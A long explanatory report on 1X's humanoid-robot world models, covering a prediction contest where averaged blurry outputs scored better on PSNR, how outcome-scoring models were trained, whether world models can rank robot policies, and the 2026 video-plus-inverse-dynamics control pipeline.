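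Speed was another obstacle to replacing thousands of real attempts with generated ones. In *Humanoid World Models*, Ali, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tried an existing 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model on two workstation processors and needed more than an hour to generate 121 frames. The team, from the University of Waterloo, built much smaller models for laboratories with one or two processors. Sharing parameters between parts of the network reduced its size by 33–53% with little loss of quality. 1X's larger baseline was fast enough for large-scale testing, but it did not respond to actions. It took 0.075 seconds to predict an image's tokens on a single graphics card, and the images were half a second apart.

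### Why worse images scored better

Revontuli improved its sampling score by making its images less realistic. A diffusion model generates a different video each time it starts from different noise, so the team generated 20 predictions of the same moment and averaged them pixel by pixel. The averaged images were sharp where the predictions matched, as on a wall, and blurred where they differed, as around EVE's moving arms.

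| Predictions averaged | PSNR, validation (higher is better) | PSNR, test (higher is better) | FID, validation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.63 | 21.05 | 40 |
| 5 | 24.52 | 22.11 | 71 |
| 20 | 24.88 | 22.42 | 91 |

Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by using an image-recognition network to compare the general appearance of a set of generated images with that of real ones. By this measure, the averaged images were more than twice as far from real ones as the single predictions were. LPIPS, which measures how different two images look to people, also got worse, rising from 0.137 to 0.201. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, improved slightly along with PSNR.

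PSNR rewards blurring because it is based on squared errors. Suppose EVE reaches for a white mug and is equally likely to lift it or miss it. One pixel will have a value of 200 if the mug is still on the counter and 50 if it is gone. A model that picks one outcome is exactly right half the time and off by 150 the other half, so its average squared error is 11,250. A model that predicts 125, which looks like a half-transparent mug, is always off by 75. Its squared error is 5,625, half as much, even though it has predicted something that cannot happen.

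The same reasoning gives the gain to expect from averaging. Call the variance of a pixel across the possible futures v, and assume that the model's predictions vary exactly as much as reality does:

Expected squared error of one prediction: v + v = 2v

Expected squared error of an average of 20: v + v/20 = 1.05v

The error falls by almost half, a gain of about 2.8 dB. Revontuli gained 2.25 dB on the validation data, not far from this estimate. The formula assumes a model that represents the possible futures perfectly, so even a perfect world model would score nearly 3 dB lower if it showed one realistic future instead of a blurry average of 20.

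Blurring also affected the ranking, because it changed a score by about as much as the gap between first and second place. Duke had applied a uniform blur to its predictions and adjusted their colours to match the earlier frames, which added about 1.6 dB. A single prediction from Revontuli's model scored 21.05 dB on the test data, less than Duke's processed 21.56. Averaging predictions raised Revontuli's score to 22.42, and further training that included the validation recordings raised it to the winning 23.00. Revontuli's model was probably still the better one, since Duke's would have scored about 20 dB without the extra processing.

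Engineers testing a policy are better off keeping the 20 predictions separate. If the robot lifts the mug in 14 of them, the model has predicted a success rate of 70%. Averaging all 20 would produce one image with a faint mug in two places, and no person or program could tell from it whether the attempt had succeeded. Mereu and colleagues acknowledged that averaging suited PSNR and left open how best to generate predictions for decision-making.

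### What happened to the evaluation stage

Monas and Jang wrote in September 2024 that 1X would announce the details of the evaluation stage after learning from the other two stages. By November, 1X had still not announced them. 1X's slides from CVPR in June 2025 describe only "Level 1" and "Level 2", compression and sampling, and OpenDriveLab's results for October have columns only for those two stages. There is no sign that 1X launched the evaluation stage later.

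1X did not say why. The stage would have been much harder to organise than the others. An organiser needs only a recording to score a predicted frame, but to score a predicted ranking of policies, 1X would have had to run each policy on EVE often enough to find out which was best, and then give entrants either the policies or a record of their movements. It had wanted a world model to avoid this kind of repeated testing. The company was also moving from EVE to NEO by then, and in June 2025 it published its own comparison between a world model's predictions and real results.

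The contest data may not have been well suited to the purpose either. A model has to be trained on failures to predict them, and 1X did not say how many of the 100 hours showed EVE failing at a task. The robot maker AgiBot deliberately included failed attempts in both the training and test data for its world model contest, which OpenDriveLab helped run in 2025. In 2026 another company, GigaAI, took up the idea behind 1X's third stage. Its *World Model Track Guide* describes a contest on how well world models can evaluate vision-language-action models, using eight robot manipulation tasks.

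## How did the 2025 model work, and which data improved it?

1X's contest had scored predicted images by how closely they matched real ones, which did not measure whether the robot had completed a task such as picking up a mug. The 2025 model predicted both the video of an attempt and whether the attempt would succeed. 1X published it on 16 June 2025 with a technical report by Daniel Ho, Jack Monas, Juntao Ren and Christina Yu. Their experiments measured how often the model predicted success or failure correctly and tested which recordings made it more accurate.

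### From starting frames to a score

The model generates video in clips of four seconds. 1X's technical report describes the steps:

1. An image encoder compresses a few starting frames from the robot's camera. A separate encoder compresses the movements the robot is to make.
2. A large network, the backbone, takes both and predicts a compressed description of the whole four seconds.
3. One decoder turns this description into video frames of 256 by 256 or 512 by 512 pixels.
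4. Another decoder turns the same description into a score for how well the task is going.

Both decoders use the same description, so the score is not an independent check on the video. If the backbone wrongly predicts that the gripper has closed around a mug, the video will probably show a grasp and the score will probably rise.

1X first trained the model on web video, then on its own recordings of teleoperated and autonomous attempts. EVE and NEO take different commands, but the encoder compresses both kinds, so one model could learn from both robots.

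1X did not report whether EVE's recordings improved predictions for NEO, and data from another robot can make predictions worse. An experiment in *GigaWorld-1* scored how closely the predicted arm followed the real one. Adding recordings of AgiBot's robots lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.15, while adding general videos of physical events barely changed it.

### How one result labels a whole recording

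Many household tasks take longer than four seconds, so the model also needs to score unfinished attempts. 1X gave the last frame of each recorded attempt a score of +1 for success or −1 for failure, and reduced the score towards zero for earlier frames. It cited a method from Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, which Ho had worked on at Everyday Robots, a robotics company owned by Alphabet. In its simplest version:

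Score label = r × γ<sup>t</sup>

Here r is +1 or −1, t is the time left until the attempt ends, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. 1X did not publish its discount factor. The table uses an illustrative factor of 0.9 per second and a ten-second attempt.

| Time in the attempt | Time left | Label if it succeeds | Label if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 seconds | +0.35 | −0.35 |
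| 6 seconds | 4 seconds | +0.66 | −0.66 |
| 10 seconds | 0 seconds | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The first image may look the same whether the robot goes on to succeed or fail. If half of such attempts succeed, the labels average zero, and zero is the best prediction. If the chance of success is p, then:

Average label = (2p − 1) × γ<sup>t</sup>

The score's sign shows whether success or failure is more likely, but its size depends on both the chance of success and the time left. With the assumed factor, an 80% chance of success with four seconds left and certain success nine seconds away both give a score of 0.39. Engineers using scores to compare two policies therefore need to do so at a similar stage of the task.

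Gokmen and colleagues tested graded labels, which are discounted by time, on robots opening latched doors. Simpler labels mark every frame of a failed attempt as a failure, even those in which the robot was doing well. In more than 2,000 real attempts, a network trained with the simpler labels caught 74% of failures, and 73% of its warnings were correct. With graded labels, these figures rose to 81% and 82%. Gokmen and colleagues had to collect about 9,000 attempts by policies to train the score, because their 2,900 human demonstrations contained no failures.

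### Why a written prompt was too loose

Most video generators take a written prompt, but 1X argued that instructions such as "grab the mug" were too vague for simulating a policy, because the robot could use either hand and hold the mug by the handle or the rim. The prompt also describes the intended result, so the model may show a successful grab even if the policy would have missed.

Specifying exact movements removes this ambiguity. From one starting image, 1X generated four futures, ranging from grabbing a mug to playing an imaginary guitar. The guitar is a particularly useful test because nothing in a kitchen suggests it. A model that guessed the robot's purpose from the objects in view would more likely show it reaching for the mug.

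1X also gave the model commands that a real NEO had carried out and compared the generated video with the real one. When NEO opened a door for a guest, the two matched closely. In another case, NEO grasped a mug that the model had no information about, so the generated gripper followed the commanded path but closed on empty space. The starting frames in a test therefore need to show every object that affects the result.

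A model given the movements does not always follow them. *GigaWorld-1* compared several ways of feeding movements into one video generator. Without any movements, the generator scored 0.16 for following the real arm's path. Adding them through the network's attention layers, which control what information is combined, left the score at 0.16. Converting them into maps aligned with the image raised the score to 0.35. 1X did not explain how its backbone combined movements with images.

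1X returned to written prompts in January 2026, when it wanted a model to choose movements. It reported that the generated videos sometimes showed NEO completing a task that the real robot failed to complete.

### More recordings of the same task

1X tested the effect of training data on three tasks:

- In Airfryer, NEO pulls out an air fryer's tray with its right hand, picks up an object from a cutting board with its left, drops it in the tray and pushes the tray back. A mistake at any step counts as failure.
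- In Arcade, EVE grasps an object with either gripper and drops it through an opening at the top of a station.
- In Shelf, EVE follows an instruction to move an object from one of four compartments to another. The object must end upright in the right place, and EVE often has to pass it between its grippers.

The team trained versions of the model on 10% to 100% of the recordings for Airfryer and Arcade. Each larger set included all of the smaller one, and every set had equal numbers of successes and failures. The team measured outcome accuracy on attempts it had kept out of training, where random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose with more data on both tasks. 1X did not say how many recordings the full sets contained, so the results do not show how many attempts a new appliance would require.

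With little data, the model generated videos in which the air fryer's tray and body were a single piece, so the whole appliance came off the counter when NEO pulled the handle. A policy that had pulled the tray out correctly would have appeared to fail. The starting image shows a handle on a box, which gives little indication of what will move when the robot pulls it. With more recordings, the model learned to separate the tray from the body and keep the tray's movement within the limits of the base.

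### Could one task help with another?

1X tested whether recordings of a different task would help with Shelf. A model trained only on Shelf data, about 216 million video tokens, had an outcome accuracy of 63.06%. Adding about 1.46 billion tokens from Arcade, nearly seven times as many, raised this to 71.17%. The model made 22% fewer errors but was still wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

1X did not give the size of the test set. The smallest set that could produce both percentages has 111 cases, with 70 correct predictions before the Arcade data and 79 after. If the set was that small, each result has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so chance could explain much of the eight-point gain. Comparing the two models' answers case by case would be more precise, but 1X did not publish that comparison.

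The 1X team attributed the gain to knowledge that applies to both tasks, such as how a gripper approaches an object and what happens in a collision. But both tasks used EVE, so the model may simply have become better at predicting what EVE's arms look like as they move. Adding the same amount of EVE video from an unrelated task would have helped separate these explanations. The experiment did not test whether the knowledge transfers from EVE to NEO.

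### Why the robots' own failures mattered most

1X also compared data from teleoperation, robots exploring by themselves, videos of people, and attempts by its policies. It found that the policies' attempts mattered most for outcome accuracy, and that the failures among them were critical. It published no figures for this comparison.

Without failures in its training data, the model generated videos in which tasks were too easy. Objects shifted into better positions for grasping, the gripper picked up things it should not have been able to grasp, and obstacles did not get in the way as they should have.

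Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a mathematical reason why this can happen. Suppose that in every recorded situation x the robot makes only one movement, a = π(x). Any prediction f(x, a) that fits these recordings can then be replaced by:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

A network can fit the data just as well if it ignores the movement. If the recordings always show a good grasp when a mug is within reach, the network can learn that mugs within reach end up in the gripper, whatever the gripper does. It needs recordings of different movements from similar situations to learn which movements fail.

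1X found that staged failures, in which an operator misses on purpose, had "obvious biases" and did not help the model recognise difficult failures by a policy. It did not describe the biases, but an operator might, for example, steer the hand well clear of a mug, while a policy closes the gripper a centimetre too early. A model could learn to recognise the wide miss and still predict success for the narrow one. Autonomous attempts were faster to collect than teleoperated ones, and they contained the mistakes that the model would later have to judge.

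Later research supports much of this. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) trained models of a robot arm on six hours of data from each of three sources. The table shows how much the predicted images differed from the real ones, measured by LPIPS (lower is better).

| Training data | Successful attempts | Missed grasps | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations by teleoperation | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
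| Free play by a human operator | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 |
| Autonomous play by the robot | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 |

The choice of training data made little difference to predictions of successful attempts but more to predictions of failures. Models trained on human-collected data most often erred by showing a success that had not happened. When Yin and colleagues used the models to estimate the success rates of policies, the one trained on human play did worst, even though that data was more varied than the demonstrations. Varied data seems to help less when it does not resemble what policies do.

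Their autonomous play was close to what 1X called policy attempts. A vision-language model proposed tasks, and a policy tried to carry them out for up to eight hours without supervision. The wording of the proposed instructions varied, which often changed the policy's behaviour and produced a wider range of mistakes.

However, some deliberately produced failures are useful training data. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations in a simulator and changed one part, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then ran the altered movements to check whether they still succeeded. In a matched comparison, they trained one model with 140 of these failures and another with 140 new failures by a policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first model scored successful movements an average of 0.124 higher than failing ones, while the second scored them 0.014 higher.

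The altered demonstrations had an advantage in the test because its failures were of the same kind. Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the result does not show that policy failures are ineffective in general. It does suggest that 1X's problem was how its operators staged failures, rather than the use of deliberate failures. An altered demonstration is identical to a success until the change, which forces the model to learn what the change does. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) argues that attempts that almost succeed are useful for a similar reason. They are hard to tell from successes, so a model has to learn small differences in position, and policies often fail in this way.

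The problem persisted in newer models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found that existing world models consistently predicted failed attempts less accurately than successful ones. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately five action-conditioned models predicted object movement in simulation. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than that of a baseline that assumed nothing would move, and two models did worse than the baseline.

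Zhao and colleagues then trained one of these models on simulated attempts, many with the position, angle or timing of the grasp slightly wrong, and added two training objectives focused on the objects. Its error fell by 28%. Failed attempts were most useful for learning how an object moves after a bad grasp, while successful ones were better for learning how it stays in the gripper after a good one. When 1X (2026) announced a new world-model laboratory in June 2026, its training plan still included data from NEO's own policies.

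### Unfamiliar objects and walking

The model performed poorly on objects that were not in its training data. In its announcement, 1X gave the example of a plant, which moved differently in the generated video than it did when NEO handled it.

This limit affects one of the main uses that 1X proposed. If NEO failed to make coffee with an unfamiliar machine in a customer's home, engineers would save the starting images and use the world model to test new policies from them. But the world model might also predict the machine's behavior wrongly. The recording of the failed attempt would help, though the air-fryer experiment suggests that a few examples may not be enough. Training on more kinds of object could reduce the problem. Yin and colleagues found that predictions for unseen objects improved steadily as they made the training set more varied.

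When NEO walked, the model reproduced small details of its movement, including the shaking of its neck, but slightly mispredicted where its body would be after each step, and these errors accumulated. If each step put the predicted robot one centimetre too far to the left, it would be 20 centimetres off after 20 steps and might miss a door handle that the real NEO could reach. 1X said these errors limited the model's use for longer journeys. In all three of 1X's data experiments, the robot started in front of the objects it had to handle, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the model predicts tasks that begin in another room.

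## Could the 2025 model tell which policy was better?

A world model can be wrong about many individual attempts and still rank two policies correctly, as long as its errors largely cancel out over hundreds of attempts. 1X compared the 2025 model's rankings with tests on a real EVE and reported that the two agreed, but published few of the numbers behind that result.

### How a world model ranks policies

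Engineers run each policy in the world model from the same recorded scenes and rank the policies by the share of simulated rollouts that the model scores as successes. Because the starting images are identical, no policy gets an easier arrangement of objects, as could happen in a real kitchen, which nobody can reset that precisely.

The main attraction of testing policies in a world model is the time and labor it could save. 1X estimated that each checkpoint would need hundreds to thousands of real attempts. At 500 each, testing 24 checkpoints would take 12,000 attempts. *GigaWorld-1* cites an earlier test of the OpenVLA policy in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, 12,000 attempts would keep one person busy for 12 working weeks. 1X's technical report also mentions AutoEval, a system that resets the objects and scores the attempts automatically. At about 850 attempts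 a day, it would need two weeks, and it works only with fixed tabletop scenes. Imagined rollouts need no robot or operator, and many can run at once. 1X did not say how much computing they required.

Engineers already had a measure that took even less work, the imitation loss, which shows how closely a policy's movements match those in recordings. 1X said in its announcement of the model that this loss typically did not correlate with real performance, so it was no use for choosing checkpoints.

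### Ten-minute runs on the Arcade task

1X checked the rankings on Arcade, the task in which EVE picks up an object and drops it through an opening. EVE worked continuously for ten minutes with a cube. An operator reset the cube if EVE failed three grasps in a row or got into a position it could not recover from.

The tests were double-blind A/B comparisons. The system picked a policy at random for each run, the operator did not know which one, and 1X combined the results afterwards. Each experiment used one robot in one place. This setup kept operators from favouring a policy and reduced the effect of day-to-day changes in the room.

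1X scored the runs with this formula:

Score = (successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts

Suppose EVE attempts 50 grasps, succeeds 20 times and needs two resets. Its score is (20 − 6 + 15) / 50, or 0.58, although its success rate is 40%.

1X said the formula rewarded policies for making attempts more often. As printed, it doesn't, because dividing by the number of attempts turns the last term into a constant:

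Score = success rate − 3 × (resets / attempts) + 0.3

A policy that made 100 attempts in the same ten minutes, with 40 successes and four resets, would also score 0.58, even though it had delivered twice as many objects.

Because the world model predicted a success rate rather than this score, 1X could check whether the two rose and fell together, but not whether the predicted success rates were accurate.

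### What 1X compared

1X first used the model to choose checkpoints. It trained two policy designs and had the model predict the success rate of checkpoints saved during training. When one checkpoint had a much higher predicted success rate than another, it was also likely to score higher on the real EVE, though the predicted and real gaps were not always similar in size.

Comparing two designs gives engineers more evidence than comparing two checkpoints, because they can look for a consistent gap throughout training. 1X compared policies that used two different image encoders, ViT-L and the smaller ViT-B. The world model predicted that the ViT-L policies would perform better. 1X then ran the most promising checkpoint of each type on EVE, and the ViT-L policy performed better.

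The company also compared policies with and without proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions. The model predicted that proprioception would help. 1X then used EVE to test the checkpoints with the highest and lowest predicted success rates, and found that the predictions correlated with the real scores. Testing the extremes reduced the time needed on the robot but made a correlation easier to find. Engineers usually have to choose among several good checkpoints, which is harder than telling the best from the worst.

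The last experiment compared two ways of selecting a movement from a policy's output, which 1X called "mu-only" and "max-conf" without defining them. The world model predicted only a small difference at any one checkpoint, but mu-only did better in its predictions across four policy architectures. 1X said this generally held on the real robot. The consistency across architectures is limited evidence that mu-only is better, because a bias in the world model could also produce it. For example, if mu-only gave smoother movements and the model tended to predict success for smooth movements, mu-only would win with every architecture whether or not it helped EVE.

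1X described the correlation between predicted and real performance as high but gave no coefficient. It plotted predicted success rates on an axis from 0 to 1 and real scores on a separate axis, which in one chart ran only from about 0.35 to 0.60. Two lines can look close on such a chart even if the model gets the size of the differences in performance wrong. 1X also did not say how many attempts each real score was based on. With 50 attempts and a 40% success rate, for example, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points for one policy's success rate and about 10 for the difference between two policies.

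All the comparisons used Arcade, for which 1X had far more training data than for Shelf, and none ranked policies on NEO. 1X built the model, chose the comparisons and ran the tests itself. Double-blind testing prevents operators from influencing a result, but it does not show whether 1X left out comparisons the model got wrong.

### Does 70% accuracy pick the better policy 90% of the time?

1X also said that a world model with 70% outcome accuracy can identify the better of two policies 90% of the time if their true success rates differ by 15 percentage points. It did not show the calculation or say how many imagined rollouts this would take, and the 90% figure depends heavily on that number.

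The calculation below is not 1X's. It assumes that the model is equally likely to misjudge a success and a failure, and that its errors are independent of each other. If p is a policy's true success rate and a is the model's outcome accuracy, then:

Predicted success rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Take policies with true success rates of 57.5% and 42.5%. With 70% accuracy, their predicted rates are 53% and 47%. The errors shrink the gap from 15 points to 6, and a smaller gap takes more rollouts to detect. To rank two policies correctly 90% of the time, the number needed for each is approximately:

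N = (1.28 / gap)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the success rates as scored, and 1.28 is the number of standard errors corresponding to 90%. The formula gives about 230 imagined rollouts per policy, compared with about 36 attempts if the scoring were perfect.

| Attempts per policy | Chance of picking the better policy, perfect scoring | Chance with 70% outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
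| 36 | 90% | 69% |
| 100 | 98% | 80% |
| 230 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The claim is therefore plausible under these assumptions, since 230 imagined rollouts are much easier to obtain than 230 real ones. Small improvements are harder to detect, and a true gap of 5 points would require about 2,050 rollouts per policy, compared with about 330 if scoring were perfect.

To tell which of two policies is better when the gap between them is 15 points, raising the model's accuracy from 63% to 71%, as happened on Shelf, would cut the number of rollouts needed from about 530 to about 200.

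Starting both policies from identical scenes further improves the comparison's reliability, as 1X argued, but only slightly when the scoring is this noisy. Suppose the two policies' real results in the same scene have a correlation of 0.5, because some scenes are harder for both. Sharing scenes would halve the number of attempts needed if scoring were perfect, but it would save only about 8% of the imagined attempts, because random scoring errors hide most of the correlation.

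### When more rollouts don't help

The calculation fails if the model overestimates one policy more than the other. In every case in the next table, each policy makes 200 attempts and the model predicts the wrong outcome for 60 of them, so its outcome accuracy is 70% for both policies.

| | Better policy | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 115 | 85 |
| Predicted successes, symmetric errors | 106 | 94 |
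| Predicted successes, if 50 of the worse policy's 60 errors are failures scored as successes | 106 | 125 |

In the last row, the worse policy scores higher, and more rollouts would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer. A much smaller bias could also hide the difference between the policies. With symmetric errors, the model scores about 34 or 35 of the worse policy's failures as successes. If it scored six more failures as successes and missed six fewer real successes, the two policies would tie.

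A bias of this kind is plausible because models trained without enough failures tend to predict success too often, as 1X itself found. Weak policies have more failures for the model to get wrong. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect with four policies on simulated two-armed tasks. Its baseline world model often invented successful grasps where the policy had failed, especially for policies with low success rates. The line that best fitted its results was:

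Predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

By this formula, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time has a predicted success rate of about 27%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time has a predicted rate of about 82%, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. The order is more likely to reverse when the model predicts one policy's mistakes more accurately than the other's. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that gets into new situations. 1X faced this risk because it wanted to compare new policy designs, whose typical mistakes may be missing from the training data.

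### What other researchers found

1X never held the competition stage in which outsiders would have ranked its policies, so the independent evidence comes from studies of other world models, mostly for robot arms. Most of these studies use the Pearson correlation, r, between predicted and real success rates. When the two rates are plotted against each other, r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

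A month before 1X's technical report, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *WorldEval* that 1X was among the first to propose testing policies in a world model but had not shown how to do it. They adapted a large version of the video generator Wan using 1,400 recordings from a two-armed robot. They then compared four policies in generated video and in more than 1,000 real trials, with Google's Gemini 2.0 judging the generated attempts. On three tasks, the average correlation between generated and real results was 0.942, compared with 0.411 for a physics simulator of the same robot.

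Four policies are a very small sample for a correlation. If the predicted and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still exceed 0.887, the lowest of the three results, about 6% of the time.

The result also depended on how the team represented the movements for the video generator. Two methods that encoded the movements themselves gave correlations of −0.862 and −0.333, so better policies tended to get worse scores. The successful method used the policy's internal representation of the movement it was about to make. This may have helped the generator distinguish good policies from bad ones by recognising the policy rather than predicting the effects of its movements. 1X's model received the movements themselves, so engineers could in principle test any new policy that issued the same kind of commands.

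*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) gives clearer evidence of bias. The researchers trained a video model on recordings from nine kinds of robot and from a physics simulator called LIBERO, including attempts by the OpenVLA policy. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the generated videos, then compared the predicted success rates with the simulator's for OpenVLA and for versions with random noise added to their movements. The first row below averages their results across four groups of tasks.

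| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | about 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The team pointed out that the model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it predicted a higher success rate for the least noisy policy than for the original, which actually succeeded about seven times as often. The predicted rate for that noisy policy has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. Even so, the model's predictions did not show a real difference of nearly 60 points. The model underestimated the familiar policy and overestimated the unfamiliar ones. The 70% calculation does not account for this kind of unequal bias.

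*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work, tested policies for real robots. According to the project's page, these included OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, and the model preserved the ranking across policy versions, sizes and checkpoints. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives a correlation of 0.78 between the model's results and real success rates. The project page still lists realistic object interaction as a weakness.

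Details of the world model unrelated to the policies can change the result considerably. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed how their model compressed images so that the next compressed image would be easier to predict. With the same training budget, this raised the correlation between the model's results and real tests by up to 0.45.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published parallel to 1X's checkpoint experiment. The team trained four types of policy and tested both final and intermediate checkpoints on four tasks, such as placing a mug on a plate and threading a rope through clips. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the world model and on a real two-armed robot. The correlations between the world-model and real-robot results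 ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99. On three of the tasks, the world model slightly overestimated how well the policies performed. The team recommended relying on it when one policy was substantially better than another.

These conditions were favourable because the team had collected about 600 recordings of free play for each task, and the 20 starting arrangements resembled those in the training data. A robot running the policy in a home would encounter objects and layouts that were not in the world model's training data.

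Two other 2026 studies reported higher correlations. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compared eight policies over 4,188 rollouts and found a correlation of 0.989 with a public leaderboard of real tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reported 0.983 across six policies, but its model received the sequence of movements for each of 540 matched attempts. Following a given sequence is easier than letting a policy react to generated images, because an error in the video can't change the policy's next movement. 1X did not say whether its policies reacted to the generated video or only proposed movements from the starting frames.

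*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. It tested seven world models on 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 50 attempts per policy on each task. Three of the five policies were versions of the same design trained on different amounts of data. The models' correlations, calculated for each task and then averaged, ranged from −0.307 to 0.597, while running the simulator a second time gave 0.942. Random variation in the attempts therefore explains little of the disagreement between the models and the simulator.

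Averaging by task is a harder test than comparing each policy's overall success rate, because a model's errors on different tasks can't cancel out. It is also closer to 1X's problem, since the company wanted to catch policies that improved at one task and got worse at another. The strong results elsewhere show that a world model can rank policies well under suitable conditions, but not that 1X's model did so beyond Arcade.

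### Could the videos show why a policy fails?

1X also proposed using the predicted videos to decide what training data to collect. Engineers might compare videos of two policies starting from the same scene, see that one did worse when an object faced a particular way, and gather more data for that situation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this idea. They found 60 pairs of simulated scenes in which a small change in an object's position, orientation or size made a policy much less reliable. For changes in orientation, the best world model identified the harder scene only 59% of the time. Across all the models and pairs, 95% of predictions understated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and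 two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

The models also showed policies failing at the wrong step of a task. When a policy had to arrange blocks by size, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its attempts and while placing it in 16%. In videos generated by a world model called DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6% of attempts and while placing it in 46%. Engineers who trusted these videos would have tried to improve how the robot placed the block, when the robot's main problem was picking it up.

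## How did the January 2026 model turn a sentence into movement?

The 2025 model needed a policy to propose movements before it could predict their result. In January 2026, 1X reversed the order. A new world model generated a video of NEO completing a task, and a second network worked out which movements would produce that video. No other policy chose NEO's arm and hand movements.

### From "pull tissue" to a moving arm

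Suppose NEO is standing in front of a box of tissues, and someone asks it to pull one out. 1X's technical post describes the steps:

1. A server receives the prompt "pull tissue" and a starting image from NEO's camera.
2. A video diffusion model with 14 billion parameters generates five seconds of video in which NEO reaches for the tissue and pulls it out.
3. The IDM compares frames of this video and infers how NEO's joints must have moved between them.
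4. NEO carries out those movements.

Hou and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "predict-then-act", and 1X took it from earlier systems named UniPi and DreamGen. As a formula:

Movements = IDM(video model(image, instruction))

The instruction goes only to the video model. 1X found that "pull tissue" occasionally produced a video of NEO picking up the whole box. The IDM cannot correct this mistake, because it receives only the frames and would convert them into the movements for lifting the box.

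Most VLAs build on vision-language models, which learn to recognise and describe a scene but learn less about how it will change. According to 1X, a VLA therefore needs tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot data to learn tasks that people find simple. 1X uses a video generator because it has already learned what usually happens when, for example, a hand pulls on a tissue. The robot data then only has to teach the system what NEO looks like and how it moves.

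NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* adds that a movement is usually easier to infer from a known outcome than from an instruction. It presents this as a hypothesis because nobody had yet compared the two approaches with everything else held equal.

Splitting the job also has a cost. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, write the two parts as a product of probabilities, which in simplified form is:

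p(video, movements | past images, instruction) = p(video | past images, instruction) × p(movements | video)

1X uses separate networks for video and movements. Ye and colleagues trained one network, DreamZero, to generate both together because they thought this would make them match more closely. 1X's design lets each network learn from different recordings, and the company made heavy use of this.

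### Three stages of training for the video model

A general video generator can produce a realistic kitchen scene that a robot can't use. 1X listed three requirements that such videos often fail to meet: the view and distances must match the robot's camera, the robot must move only in ways its joints allow, and objects must not do impossible things, such as jump from one place to another.

In an example from NVIDIA's article, Google's Veo 3.1 received an image of a robot arm beside a toaster and a prompt to show the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The arm moved smoothly towards both objects in the right order. But its two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand almost at once, and the lever never went all the way down. No IDM could recover sensible commands for the original gripper from a video of a different hand.

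1X adapted its generator to NEO in stages, each with less data that was closer to the robot:

| Network | Stage | Training data | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | Pretraining | Web-scale video | How people and objects move |
| Video model | Mid-training | 900 hours of egocentric human video | How handling objects looks from the doer's viewpoint |
| Video model | Fine-tuning | 70 hours of robot data | What NEO looks like and how it can move |
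| IDM | Separate training | 400 hours of unfiltered robot data | Which movements connect two frames |

1X did not name the generator it started from. At least one openly available model, Wan 2.1, was the same size, and Ye and colleagues used it for DreamZero.

After training on the 900 hours of human video, the model could generate first-person views of people's hands handling things, but it still did poorly at showing NEO doing the same. Training on the 70 hours of robot data fixed this. That data covered a narrow range of tasks. 1X had filtered it for tabletop tasks with NEO's hands in view, and 69.4% of the segments showed picking, 29.3% showed placing and 1.3% showed anything else. If all segments were equally long, that 1.3% would be about an hour of video.

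1X classed pulling a tissue as a new task for the model. The model could learn from the robot recordings how NEO's hand closes on an object and lifts it, but it had to learn mostly from videos of people how to pinch a corner of paper and pull while the box stays put. The same is true of two-handed tasks, which 1X said were absent from its robot data.

The recordings also needed written descriptions so that the model could learn which words go with which motions. Many egocentric datasets have only brief descriptions, so 1X had a vision-language model write longer captions, a technique OpenAI had used for its image generator DALL-E 3. To take an invented example, a longer caption for a clip labelled "pull tissue" might read, "The right hand reaches for the white box, pinches the tissue sticking out of the top and pulls it upwards, leaving the box on the table." Unlike the two-word label, this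 caption distinguishes the intended motion from lifting the box.

1X said longer captions help because they resemble the detailed text that came with the generator's original training videos and describe the motion more clearly. The company did not say whether it also expands a user's request before generating the video. If it does not, the model has to work from a two-word request after training on whole sentences.

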